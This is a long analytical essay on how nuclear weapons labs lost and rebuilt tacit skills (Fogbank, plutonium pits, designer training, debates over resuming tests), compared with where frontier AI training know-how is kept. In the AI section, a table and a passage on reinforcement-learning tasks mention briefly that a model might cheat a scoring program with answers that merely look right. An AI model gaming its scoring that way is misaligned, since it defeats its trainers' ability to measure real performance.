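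Miller's greatest worry for the laboratories is overconfidence, which was also the danger in the earlier moratorium. Difficult experiments may help, because they can still prove designers wrong. Livermore finished building the National Ignition Facility in 2009 but did not achieve ignition, its main goal in fusion research, until December 2022. Staff who worked through those years had many chances to learn the limits of their predictions. In this respect, the facility's laser is a better substitute for testing than a simulation, although an experiment on a tiny capsule of fuel cannot check a designer's judgment about a complete weapon.

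### Training people who have never seen a test

An article from about 2000, posted online by the Los Alamos Study Group, a watchdog group, reported that for several years after 1992 the weapons laboratories had made little effort to recruit successors to their experienced designers or pass on what those designers knew. By the time of the article, half of the Los Alamos designers with test experience were in their mid-fifties and likely to retire within four years. John Pedicini, one of the youngest designers there, was 43.

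Los Alamos set up a classified course, the Theoretical Institute for Thermonuclear and Nuclear Studies (TITANS), where new designers could learn formally from people who had worked on tests. The laboratories also collected old records and interviewed staff who were about to retire. Some test data from the 1950s and 1960s had sat in filing cabinets for decades, and Gusterson describes how designers had to interpret it using current physics. This preservation work continues, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) devoted an issue of its magazine to capturing and sharing knowledge.

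Records and courses probably work best while the people who produced the data can still answer questions. The first trainees after 1992 could ask them why a measurement looked odd or what the team had expected. Their own students will have to learn from people who have never carried out a nuclear test. Stewardship has lasted more than three decades, but this second handover is only beginning, so it is too early to know how much expertise will survive it.

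### Sims's reply

In 2007 Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, challenged the idea that weapons knowledge was gradually disappearing. He pointed out that this knowledge was spread over many specialties, and design was only one of them. An explosives chemist or an engineer could keep learning from non-nuclear work even while designers could not test. Losing a few dozen designers to retirement would therefore matter less than it seemed.

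Sims did find that some skills had lapsed. With no new weapon to develop, designers and engineers had stopped cooperating in some of the ways that such work required. They relearnt how to do so when they started a new design project. Industrial firms lose experience in a similar way when teams break up. The laboratories could recover these skills because both groups still worked there and had kept up their own parts of the job.

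He also found that surveillance had created new skills. During the Cold War, new weapons regularly replaced old ones, so there was less need to know how warheads aged over several decades. People who inspect and assess old warheads have since had to learn this.

Even so, Sims expected uninvention within a generation or two if all the work ended and the laboratories closed. MacKenzie and Spinardi expected much the same from a total halt, but they disagree with Sims about a partial one, and experience since 1995 favours Sims. Keeping the institutions open, with demanding work for most of their staff, has been very expensive, but it appears to have preserved much of the expertise that MacKenzie and Spinardi thought was at risk.

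### How many experienced designers are left

The available counts all point downwards, but they come from different people and cover slightly different groups.

| Date | Estimate | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| About 1976 | 80 | Good designers, at the peak |
| Late 1980s | 50 to 70 | Designers, by two interviewees' estimates |
| About 2000 | About 50 | People with both weapons know-how and test experience |
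| 2012 | Low to mid teens | Nuclear scientists with weapons testing experience |

The first two rows come from MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviews, and the third from the article posted by the Los Alamos Study Group. The 2012 figure is from Thomas D'Agostino, then head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the federal agency responsible for the weapons complex. Brannen reported in *Nuke Expert Pool Shrinking* that everyone in government service who had designed and tested weapons would retire within about five years.

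Nobody appears to have published a newer count. The forecast implied that the number would reach zero by about 2017, but a few people who had worked on tests were still at Los Alamos in 2021. A designer who was 30 at the time of the last test would be 64 in 2026, so probably very few designers with test experience still work full time. Some retired designers continue to advise or review, as Miller's recent report shows, but they won't be available much longer either.

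The laboratories have generally been able to recruit. Mitch Ambrose of the American Institute of Physics reported in 2023 that their directors had added thousands of staff in recent years and were now focusing on keeping them. The federal workforce has been less stable. The Department of Energy dismissed several hundred NNSA employees in February 2025, soon reinstated most of them, and furloughed about 1,400 during a government shutdown that October. These employees mainly oversee the weapons complex, while the designers work for the contractors that run the laboratories, so the cuts threaten supervision more than design skill.

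### Designing warheads again

For most of the time since 1992, designers have worked on extending the lives of old weapons. Miller warns that the laboratories' ability to make major modifications has weakened from too little practice. Even a designer with thirty years of experience may never have taken a new weapon to production.

That is beginning to change, as Livermore develops the W87-1 warhead for land-based missiles and Los Alamos works on the W93 for submarines. Miller describes the latest designs as different in some details from anything the country has tested, but close enough to past tests for the existing data to apply. These designs give designers more practice than routine maintenance does, and they also require more judgment, because someone has to decide what counts as close enough.

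In 1974 Miller took charge of a team whose design had not performed as expected. The team designed, built and tested a completely different version in about four months. Programmes now take far longer. Miller mainly blames fragile factories that lack capacity, along with unclear authority and a reluctance to take risks. He denies that the lack of testing contributes at all. The difficulty of remaking Fogbank, a warhead material, and of making plutonium pits supports his point about the factories. But fast development is also a skill, and few people still at the laboratories can have practised it.

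### The dispute over resuming tests

The US government is still under orders to remain ready for an underground nuclear test. In its plan for the 2018 fiscal year, the NNSA estimated that it would need 6 to 10 months to prepare a simple test, 24 to 36 months for a fully instrumented one, and about five years for a test to develop a new capability. A simple test would be enough for a political demonstration, but designers would learn more from a fully instrumented one. None of these estimates has been tested, and most of the people who used to prepare the shafts, instruments and containment have left.

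Mark Schneider, an analyst at the National Institute for Public Policy, argued in September 2025 that more than thirty years without tests had made American weapons less reliable. In his view, stewardship is usually like putting an aircraft into service without a test flight, and the laboratories have a vested interest in defending it. He also thought that testing would cost less than stewardship, and suggested that the roughly $400 million a year spent operating the National Ignition Facility would be enough to pay for it. Miller, who wrote his report as a reply to Schneider, points out that the testing programme cost $548 million in 1985, or about $1.6 billion in today's money.

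Miller also doubts that a few tests would do much for designers' judgment. The tests would probably succeed, and could make people even more overconfident. A long series of tests of new and difficult designs, with permission to fail, could cure overconfidence, but he thinks the expense is unjustified. If he is right, a government cannot restore this kind of expertise by briefly lifting a ban, because designers would need repeated practice and some failures.

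On 29 October 2025 President Trump ordered nuclear testing to begin "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) noted that he had addressed the order to the Department of War, which does not test nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy tests them in many ways, but without nuclear explosions. Officials' later remarks did not make clear whether Trump wanted explosive tests. Experts quoted by Losey (2025), in *Experts*, warned that other countries would follow an American test with their own and use them to catch up on nuclear knowledge.

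In 2026, US administration officials differed in how definitely they spoke about resuming nuclear tests. *US to Return to Nuclear Tests on Equal Basis, Without Atmospheric Explosions* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the State Department's Christopher Yeaw as saying in February that testing would resume, though without huge explosions in the atmosphere. In March, according to Reuters' *State Dept* (2026), his colleague Thomas DiNanno told senators that the government had not decided what form a testing programme would take. DiNanno accused Russia and China of secretly testing nuclear weapons, which both deny, and said this put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage".

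In May, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told another Senate committee that there was no technical need for a nuclear explosion, but that the president might have "other reasons" to order one, according to the Russian state news agency TASS (*US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing*). On 30 September, NNSA (2026) announced that it had set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connected the experiment to the allegations against China. By early October 2026, the United States had not resumed explosive nuclear testing.

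Officials who favour testing have mostly argued that the country should match its rivals. Those responsible for the stockpile still say they can assess it without a nuclear explosion. Their confidence is some evidence that stewardship has preserved the necessary skill, but overconfidence is one of the main concerns, which weakens that evidence.

### Forgetting as an aim of disarmament

Losing the skill to design nuclear weapons may be desirable to people who want to abolish them. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that governments can make disarmament harder to reverse by dismantling the whole system behind the weapons, including its institutions and materials as well as the bombs. The erosion of tacit knowledge is part of that process.

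MacKenzie and Spinardi thought that lost skills would make a country spend considerable time and effort rebuilding its arsenal after a long halt, which would give other countries a better chance of noticing. They thought this would not be enough alone, and that governments would also have to control nuclear materials and come to believe that they were safer without the weapons.

Stockpile stewardship is meant to preserve weapons design skill without nuclear testing. Governments imposing an AI moratorium would have to decide whether to preserve AI developers' skills in a similar way. Keeping frontier developers in practice would make it easier to resume training under supervision, but also easier for someone to break the moratorium quickly.

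## Remaking Fogbank and plutonium pits after production stopped

Stockpile stewardship gave weapons designers demanding work after 1992, but some of the factories that had made warhead parts closed. The weapons complex has since had to restart production of plutonium pits and of a material code-named Fogbank, which is used in the W76 warhead carried on US Navy submarine missiles.

### Losing and restarting the Fogbank line

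The government keeps secret what Fogbank is made of and what it does in the weapon. Workers at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee made it in the 1980s. According to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes That’s So Secret*, Y-12 closed the building where they made it after finishing the last W76 warhead in 1989. Y-12 later dismantled the production equipment, except for a pilot plant that could make small test batches. Nobody was yet planning to refurbish the W76.

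The refurbishment began in 2000 and required new Fogbank. The fullest account of what followed is *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. It found that NNSA had lost knowledge of how to make the material. NNSA had few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left.

At the outset, NNSA ranked Fogbank among the programme's highest risks. It thought its staff would need two years to relearn the process, so it planned to open a new plant in March 2005, two and a half years before the first refurbished warhead was due. It also planned to have them practise in the pilot plant in the meantime and to develop a substitute that was easier to make, but it carried out none of these three precautions properly.

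The new plant started about a year late. It was the first manufacturing facility Y-12 had built in thirty years, and the contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and calibrate instruments. NNSA and the contractor also disagreed about the safety rules. NNSA insisted on stricter ones late in the project, so the contractor had to install equipment that could withstand earthquakes and severe weather. The manager of the W76 programme could not settle the disagreement because the people building the plant reported to a different office.

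Staff used the pilot plant from 2000 until 2003, when NNSA moved its funding to other weapons. NNSA restored some of the money in 2004, and staff then discovered that certain techniques strongly affected the quality of the product. They might have learnt more if they had done all the work NNSA planned.

NNSA abandoned the substitute early on. Los Alamos could not show by simulation that the substitute would behave exactly like Fogbank, and the Navy preferred a material that had been through nuclear tests. NNSA was also confident that it could make Fogbank because it had done so before. Yet its own report on lessons from refurbishing another warhead, the W87, listed "we did it before so we can do it again" among assumptions that are often wrong.

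In March 2007, six months before the first warhead was due, NNSA found problems in the final batches of Fogbank. It declared a "Code Blue", which made the material a priority for its laboratories and factories. By its own account, NNSA began producing Fogbank successfully in spring 2008. Arms Control Wonk's *W76 LEP Back on Track* (2008) reported that Y-12 had finished its first set of refurbished parts by August. The first complete warhead followed in September, a year late.

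GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. NNSA spent $22 million on the production problems and $23 million on trying again to develop a substitute. The other $24 million went to Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles warheads, which had to keep its technicians in practice while it waited. Some accounts add the $23 million to the $69 million, which counts it twice. The $69 million was about 2% of the $3.1 billion that NNSA then expected the refurbishment to cost, though GAO complained that NNSA changed this estimate almost every year. The Navy had to replace ageing parts in warheads that it had expected to exchange for refurbished ones.

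GAO noticed that the warhead's delay was almost exactly as long as the plant's. The plant started up in about March 2006 and was making usable Fogbank two years later, roughly the time NNSA had allowed, which suggests that NNSA had estimated the relearning time well. Lost knowledge made those two years necessary, but the warhead was late because the plant was late. Lost skill probably contributed to the plant's delay too, since Y-12 had so little recent experience of building anything like it.

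### The impurity nobody knew about

Los Alamos published an account of the problem in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal* in 2009. According to The War Zone's summary, most of the original workers were no longer available, so the new team reconstructed the process from historical records and ran it in a building that met modern health and safety requirements. The result was too pure because the modern process removed more of an impurity found in the old starting material, and Fogbank did not work as intended without it.

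The original makers had not known this. They had run into similar failures without tracing the cause, and their instructions did not mention the impurity. Once the new team understood its role, they changed the process to include it deliberately and began to monitor the amount.

Neither better records nor an overlap between old and new staff would have passed on this knowledge about the impurity, because nobody had it. Collins's laser builders could copy a working laser without understanding every detail, but there was no working Fogbank line to copy. The old line had worked because it happened to keep receiving the same kind of material. Continued production would have kept it working, at least until a supplier changed something. Storing some of the old starting material might also have helped, because the new team could have compared it with their own.

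Still, if one of the original workers had remembered the earlier failures, the team might have looked for the cause sooner. Los Alamos National Laboratory now tries to preserve such memories by filming experienced staff as they explain their work, and says it has made more than 100 of these recordings over eight years. The recordings can preserve a detail that nobody understood at the time, as long as somebody noticed it.

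The account comes from one of the laboratories that solved the problem, and secrecy prevents outsiders from checking it. But the mechanism is plausible, and there is no reason to think it is unique to Fogbank. Any process may depend on something its operators have never had to think about. A long halt makes such dependencies more likely to cause trouble, because the suppliers, building, safety rules and staff may all have changed by the time work resumes. The new team then has to work out which changes matter.

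In this case, the weapons complex came to understand Fogbank better than its original makers had, because restarting production forced people to explain something their predecessors had got right by accident. NNSA said the new Fogbank was "as good as, if not better than" the old.

### The argument over the cause

NNSA denied in August 2009 that it had forgotten how to make Fogbank. In a set of questions and answers, which appears in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it admitted that retirements had complicated the work, but said it had never lost the recipe and had faced only the problems expected when starting production of a complex material. It had been less defensive eight months earlier in a letter to GAO, where it generally agreed with the audit and acknowledged that its funding priorities had kept it from fully carrying out the risk-reduction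 plan for one weapon, apparently the W76.

The impurity helps reconcile the two positions. NNSA had a recipe, or at least enough records to reconstruct one. But people who followed it in a new plant got faulty Fogbank, so GAO was also right that NNSA no longer knew how to make the material.

Arms-control groups place more blame on bad management. Walter Pincus of the *Washington Post* had presented Fogbank as evidence that the country lacked trained nuclear workers and modern factories. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *More Fog on FOGBANK* (2009) replied that GAO's evidence showed poor planning and incompetent managers had done at least as much harm. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* complained that people had used the episode to argue for entirely new warheads, when NNSA had only needed to put some emphasis on restarting production.

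Everyone in this dispute stood to gain from a particular answer. The critics opposed new warheads, so it suited them to blame managers. NNSA had wanted a replacement warhead without an expensive speciality material, and by 2009 it also needed to show that its factories worked. The Federation of American Scientists' *Thought for the day, courtesy of Fogbank* (2009) agreed that poor records and retirements had caused the loss, although that explanation was less convenient for an opponent of nuclear weapons.

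The refurbishment of the B61 bomb, which GAO examined in the same audit, supports the critics. It was planned as poorly as the Fogbank work, but it involved no forgotten manufacturing process. NNSA set fixed delivery dates before it knew whether it could reuse an important material. When tests showed that it couldn't, NNSA tried to make a substitute and failed. It finished on time only because the military relaxed a requirement and cut the number of bombs, and because NNSA could salvage the original material from retired bombs.

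NNSA did not fully correct these habits. GAO eventually closed its recommendation on realistic schedules as not implemented, because the problem had continued in later programmes. It also closed as not implemented its recommendation that the builders of a new plant coordinate with the managers of the warhead that depends on it. By then, GAO was finding similar problems with facilities for nearly every material in a nuclear weapon.

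GAO's combined explanation is the most convincing. With better management, the two years of relearning need not have delayed the warhead, but they would still have been necessary.

### Restarting pit production

NNSA has much better records for pits than it had for Fogbank. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado mass-produced pits until 1989, when federal agents raided it over suspected environmental crimes. Jason Kritter, who runs the weapons data division at Los Alamos National Laboratory, writes in the laboratory's magazine that Rocky Flats teams made thousands of pits and documented every process in detail, and that the laboratory still relies on these records. Los Alamos has also built a search tool called Terrier, which uses AI to find material in more than two million documents, including some from Rocky Flats. The tool's manager estimates that cataloguing and indexing the laboratory's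 eight decades of documents by hand would have taken about 2,000 years.

Even with these records, the restart has taken far longer than Fogbank's. The work moved to PF-4, a plutonium building at Los Alamos, where the laboratory made a short run of pits for the W88, another submarine warhead, between 2007 and about 2011. It made at most 11 in a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapon “Pit” Production*. In October 2024 NNSA accepted the first new pit for Livermore's W87-1 warhead, about 13 years after the W88 run ended and 35 years after Rocky Flats stopped.

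The W88 run is the best evidence about skill. Eighteen years after mass production ended, a small team could make pits good enough for the stockpile. Los Alamos had worked with plutonium throughout the gap and had made pits for test devices before 1992, so its staff did not start from nothing. Sims saw lapsed design skills recover in a similar way.

But a team that can make 11 pits a year has not necessarily learnt to make 80. Rocky Flats had people who knew how to keep quality constant on a large production line, and most of them must have retired long ago. Detailed records may help their successors, but nobody will know how much those records leave out until a new line is running at a similar rate.

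The lack of buildings has been a more obvious obstacle. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapon “Pit” Production Options for Congress* describes how Congress rejected a large new factory, the Modern Pit Facility, in 2005, and how the government put off another plutonium project in 2012. A production line is also not enough, because each pit needs supporting work, such as chemical analysis, that takes up separate laboratory space. Congress had some reason to hesitate, since some people argued that the country would need few or no new pits for decades. Low production can therefore result from low demand and a decision not to spend the money, rather than from a loss of ability.

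Safety approval is a separate constraint on pit production. In 2013 the director of Los Alamos stopped most work in PF-4 because of weaknesses in its safeguards against accidental chain reactions, and the building took years to return to full operation. Even skilled plutonium workers have to wait until safety specialists approve a job. Those specialists also need training and experience, so a shortage of them is a loss of skill too, but NNSA could not fix it by teaching more people to make pits.

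The table compares the two restarts.

| | Fogbank | Pits |
|---|---|---|
| End of original production | About 1989 | 1989 |
| Records | Few, with no mention of the impurity | Detailed |
| People | Almost all the experts had left | Los Alamos staff kept working with plutonium |
| Buildings | New plant, about a year late | A small line in PF-4, with several larger plants proposed but not built |
| Time to restart | 8 years from the start of the refurbishment to the first warhead | 18 years from the end of mass production to a small run |
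| Likeliest main obstacle | Relearning the process, with too little time left for it | Production capacity |

American law calls for a capacity of 80 pits a year by 2030. The government planned to make at least 30 at Los Alamos and 50 at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, which has long worked with plutonium but has never made pits. NNSA acknowledged in 2021 that the South Carolina plant would not be ready in time. It was still unfinished in late 2026, so national output must have been far below the target.

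NNSA has adopted one remedy for the kind of confusion that delayed Fogbank. A formal agreement requires the office responsible for plutonium to report on pit production to the managers of the W87-1 every quarter. GAO thought this would reveal problems earlier but not guarantee that the pits arrived on time.

### Keeping makers and designers in practice

Simulation preserves design skill more easily than manufacturing skill, as the search for a Fogbank substitute shows. In 2000 Los Alamos could not predict confidently enough how a different material would behave. By 2007 its simulations had improved enough that NNSA revived the idea of a substitute, and the laboratory expected to certify one by the end of 2009. Designers had become better at predicting how a substitute would behave while factory workers were relearning how to make the original. If the new plant had failed again, the designers'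 work could have given the Navy a usable warhead without Fogbank.

During a halt, designers can still practice by doing calculations, but factory workers have no substitute as close to their real work. A simulation includes only what its builders know or suspect is important, so it probably would not have revealed the impurity before someone made a bad batch.

Simulation has not made weapons designers quick to train. Leslie Sherrill, a physicist at Los Alamos, says that people in weapons design physics still take 5 to 10 years to become truly productive, which is no shorter than the time designers gave MacKenzie and Spinardi in the late 1980s. The laboratory's TITANS course alone lasts three years, and its 10 to 15 students spend up to 20 hours a week on it. The training is slow and expensive, but new designers can go through it without a nuclear test or a working pit factory.

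The practical side of testing is more like manufacturing. Ron Cosimi, a retired nuclear test director, told the Los Alamos National Laboratory magazine that knowledge in his day "went from one brain to another, and now a lot of it is gone". Simulating an explosion does not teach someone how to prepare a shaft or install instruments for a real one.

Manufacturing skills probably need continued production, but the amount may be small. Even at Fogbank's pilot plant, staff learned which techniques mattered, and they might have learned more if NNSA had not interrupted the work. Staying in practice can be expensive, though. Pantex spent $24 million on about a year of readiness, slightly more than NNSA spent solving the Fogbank production problems. Keeping a Fogbank line open throughout the 1990s might have cost NNSA more than closing it did. The case for continuous production is stronger for skills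 that take longer to rebuild or that the country may need at short notice.

Lost manufacturing skill is easier to detect once work restarts. NNSA's faulty batches in 2007 clearly showed a problem, whereas designers who have become overconfident may not realize it for years. But while a factory is closed, there are no faulty batches to reveal the loss, so it can stay hidden until someone needs the product. Other materials may cause similar trouble. In March 2020, GAO's Allison Bawden told Congress that future warheads would require newly made explosives, including some that NNSA had not produced at scale since 1993.

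## What frontier training know-how consists of and where it is kept

The written instructions for Fogbank left out an impurity because nobody had known that it mattered. AI models are also trained from written instructions, but a computer carries them out, so an experienced worker cannot supply a missing step without writing it down. The code, settings and data behind a model are therefore a nearly complete record of what its makers did, but they show much less about why the makers did it, what else they tried, and how they noticed when something went wrong.

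Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, which developers measure in fragments called tokens. Post-training then makes the model useful through worked examples and reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and a program or another model scores the results.

The leading companies publish little about either stage. Probably the fullest public account of a modern run is Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025). It describes how the company, which hosts open AI models, built a model called SmolLM3. The model has 3 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and was trained on 11 trillion tokens using 384 chips for nearly a month. By the usual rule of thumb, that took about 2 × 10²³ calculations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, tentatively estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 took roughly 300 times as many.

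A 2025 podcast in which OpenAI staff discussed training GPT-4.5 is a useful source on problems at the largest scale. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* is a set of machine-generated notes on the podcast, so its details deserve some caution.

The table gives an approximate division of the work between files and people.

| Part of the work | In code, logs, papers or weights | Mostly in people |
|---|---|---|
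| Choosing data | Datasets, filters and the final mixture | Which mixtures are worth testing |
| Predicting from small runs | Past results and the curves fitted to them | Which results will hold at full size |
| Unstable runs and failed hardware | Monitoring logs, alerts and saved versions of the model | Whether an odd signal matters, and where to look first |
| Reinforcement-learning tasks | Existing tasks, scoring programs and training code | What makes a new task useful, and how a model might cheat it |
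| Evaluation | Test questions and scores | When a good score is misleading |
| Coordination | Schedules and design documents | Who knows what, and whose warning to take seriously |

### Choosing data and trusting small experiments

Developers have to decide how much text to take from each source, and they can't work this out by reasoning alone. Training on a large archive of scientific papers can make small models worse, even though the papers look like ideal material. Earlier research had recommended making computer code a quarter of the mixture. When Hugging Face tried this, SmolLM3's scores on English tests dropped, so the company settled on 10%. Anyone can now copy that mixture, but a team with a different model or new data would have to test again. Because the team couldn't test everything, much would depend on its sense of what to try.

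Teams usually make these choices using short or small training runs. Hugging Face tested its full-size model on 100 billion tokens, less than 1% of the final amount. The real run's speed collapsed within hours. The storage system could not hold all 24 terabytes of data, so it kept dropping files and fetching them again. Engineers fixed that, but the slowdowns continued. The program that fed data to the chips was building an index that grew with the planned length of the run, and the tests had been too short for anyone to notice the effect.

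OpenAI staff fit curves to the results of smaller training runs to predict how a larger model will perform. These "scaling laws" have the same mathematical form as Wright's learning curve, with computing power, data or model size in place of cumulative output. According to Deciphr AI, the team spent about a year on preparation and trial runs before training GPT-4.5, and was still surprised by how differently some parts of its method scaled. The predictions also depended heavily on which measure of performance the team chose. A company can store the curves and the data behind them, but someone has to decide how far to trust them beyond the range of past runs. Weapons designers had to make a similar decision about their codes, though OpenAI could run the full-scale test.

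### Keeping a long run going

New kinds of chip fail often early in a large training run and less often later, as engineers come to understand them. OpenAI started training GPT-4.5 with known problems unresolved, because fixing everything first would have taken too long. Its staff then judged the run's health from many noisy measurements, which one employee compared to reading tea leaves.

Expert judgment could also fail. When the GPT-4.5 team faced several seemingly unrelated faults, its members voted on the likely cause, and the correct answer got the fewest votes. It was a rare error in the sum function of PyTorch, a widely used open-source library. Fixing it removed all the symptoms. Once engineers have corrected the code, nobody needs experience to benefit from the fix.

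Hugging Face's worst problem in training SmolLM3 appeared after 1 trillion tokens. The usual measure of training progress looked normal, but SmolLM3 was scoring below its predecessor at the same stage, a model with little more than half as many parameters. The team could see this because it had saved versions of the older model throughout training. It had also tested nearly every other change separately, so it suspected the code that split the new model across chips. That code was giving different parts of the model the same random starting values. Engineers found and fixed the mistake within a day of noticing the gap, then restarted training from the beginning.

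Good records helped most there, but memory mattered too. Hugging Face had fixed the earlier slowdown by copying in an older data-feeding program that it knew to be fast, but the training measurements then became noisier. Someone recognised the pattern from a bug several years before, in which the program had shuffled whole documents but not the passages within them. Copying the old program let the team use a solution without having to understand it, but also introduced a flaw that a team without that memory would probably have taken longer to find.

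Some of this work has become easier. In 2022 Meta published the logbook from training its OPT-175B model, which shows that staff restarted the run by hand at least 35 times in about two months because of hardware failures. Hugging Face trained a model on fewer chips in 2025 and described the rest of the month as relatively uneventful once it had fixed its bugs.

### Building tasks and judging results

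Reinforcement learning depends partly on knowledge of its algorithms, which Hugging Face says are notoriously hard to implement correctly, since a tiny mistake can waste days of computing. Public libraries now include working versions, so a new team can mostly avoid this difficulty.

The other is how to design the tasks, which leading companies rarely explain. A useful task has to be hard enough to teach the model something, but not so hard that the model never succeeds. Its scoring program must also reject answers that merely look right. A company can store its finished tasks, but as models improve, they solve the old tasks every time and learn nothing more from them, so somebody has to keep inventing new ones.

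Evaluation needs judgment for a similar reason. Hugging Face ran SmolLM3 through a long list of standard tests, but its staff also spent time talking to the model and found that a bug had deleted every system message (the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave) from part of the training data. An earlier model, trained on a dataset that looked excellent on paper, answered "How are you?" with equations. Neither fault takes much expertise to recognise, but someone has to think of checking for it. They can then turn the check into an automatic test.

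### Hundreds of people or three

GPT-4.5 took hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort. The model's designers had to work closely with the people who built the computing systems, starting six to nine months before the training run. The knowledge was spread across many specialties, as in the weapons laboratories.

Repeating an achievement takes far fewer people than doing it the first time. Hugging Face estimates that two or three people with enough computing power could probably pretrain a model like Meta's Llama 3 today. The GPT-4.5 team thought that better systems had made it much easier to train GPT-4 again. A later team also inherits working code and settings from earlier ones. Moonshot, a Chinese company, based the architecture of its Kimi K2 model on DeepSeek-V3, and Meta started Llama 3 from Llama 2. Soviet physicists got much less help from their description of the American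 bomb, because they still had to build the bomb themselves.

The estimate covers only pretraining, and Llama 3 was well behind the frontier by the time Hugging Face made the estimate. It also gives the number of people needed, but not how skilled they must be. Hugging Face's team had already trained several generations of models. It calls training "a learning-by-doing discipline" and expects a team that trains a model every quarter to improve much faster than one that does so once a year. Three newcomers with the same code and chips might do much worse, but nobody appears to have tested this.

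### What other teams have managed to rebuild

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 at a cost of about $43,000 for a week of computing, according to Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in Willison (2026). In January 2026, Karpathy could train a model that exceeded GPT-2's score on a set of tests in about three hours, for $73. The cost has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 each year.

Part of this fall in cost came from better and cheaper chips. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, cites two analyses which found that the computation needed to reach GPT-2's level fell by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year. On those figures, better methods account for roughly half of the fall in cost, measured by how many times the cost halved.

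METR also studied a public contest to train a small version of GPT-2 as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a speed-up of about 31 times. Every one of the 77 records came with its code and a description. METR sorted them by where the idea had come from:

| Source of the idea | Combined speed-up |
|---|---|
| Taken directly from a paper or software library | 6.7 times |
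| Adapted from earlier work | 3.0 times |
| Invented during the contest | 1.6 times |

The three figures multiply to give the total. Most of the improvement therefore came from published ideas, which is good evidence that people in this field can achieve a lot with explicit knowledge. One of the inventions, a method called Muon for adjusting a model's parameters, later helped train large models such as Kimi K2. But METR warns that the record omits contributors' failed attempts, and that a model small enough to train on eight chips is a poor guide to what matters at the frontier.

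Companies that release their models' weights provide evidence closer to the frontier. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index of capabilities. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) added that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Some of the trailing companies had much less computing power. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored within two points of GPT-5, which was then less than six months old. Epoch's rough estimates suggest that Kimi K2.5 took about a tenth as much computing to train.

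The true lag may be longer than four months. Epoch compares the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and suggested that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, notes that Epoch's index has put the gap at roughly three to seven months since DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, and that standard tests leave out the coding tools that companies train their models to use. Even eight months is a short lag for a technology whose leaders keep so much secret.

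But a follower, unlike the leader, knows from the start that a capability is possible, can study a working product, and can train its own model on that product's answers, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* raises the question of whether Chinese and open-model companies can keep up in this way. To the extent that they do, the short lag is better evidence of how easily a team can copy a capability from a working model than of whether it could have developed the capability itself.

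### Secrecy, pay and expensive failures

The leading companies have become less open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies were especially secretive about their training data and computing. The researchers changed some of the questions and added several companies, so the averages are not strictly comparable. But individual companies' scores also fell. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, OpenAI's dropped by 14 points, Meta's by 29 and the French developer Mistral's by 37. Anthropic rose from fifth to second among the six companies that the index has covered since 2023.

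Even open developers leave things out of their papers. In *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, Tunstall says that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper. He helped write Hugging Face's playbook, which is meant to fill that gap. The company has also published a manual on training across many chips, based on more than 4,000 experiments, according to The Decoder's *Hugging Face explains how train large AI models in the "Ultra-Scale Playbook"*.

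Secret and tacit knowledge look the same from outside, because in both cases nobody can reproduce the work from publications. Unlike tacit knowledge, however, a confidential record of which data mixtures failed is as easy to copy as a public one, and it remains at the company after its author resigns. Falling disclosure therefore shows that outsiders would find it harder to restart frontier training without the companies' files, but it is weak evidence that the companies themselves depend on unwritten knowledge.

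High pay is just as hard to interpret. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, replied that only a few senior people had received offers of that kind. Even so, companies clearly pay a great deal for experienced researchers, and at least three things could explain it:

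- **Tacit skill.** The researcher has learned from many runs when to trust a result and where to look for a fault.
- **Secrets.** The researcher knows what a rival has tried, and can say so without taking a single file.
- **General talent.** The researcher would be outstanding in any technical field and could learn this one quickly.

If companies were mainly paying for secrets, the pay a researcher could get should drop sharply after a year away from a leading laboratory, because the secrets would be out of date. If they were paying for general talent, they should offer a brilliant physicist with no AI experience about as much as an AI researcher. A lasting premium for people who have managed large training runs would be the best sign of tacit skill. The public data on pay are too sparse and unreliable to distinguish between these explanations.

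Pay also rises with the amount of money a researcher controls. If a company spends $1 billion on computing for a model, a researcher whose choices cut that cost by 5% saves $50 million. That could justify a very high salary even if several hundred other people could do nearly as well.

Failures by rich companies are better evidence that money and published methods are not enough. Meta had ample chips and had already built three generations of Llama models, but Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported the next month that Meta had postponed the largest version because engineers were struggling to improve it. Hugging Face put a tombstone next to Llama in its playbook's list of thriving open model families. Apple announced in January 2026 that it would base its next models on Google's Gemini.

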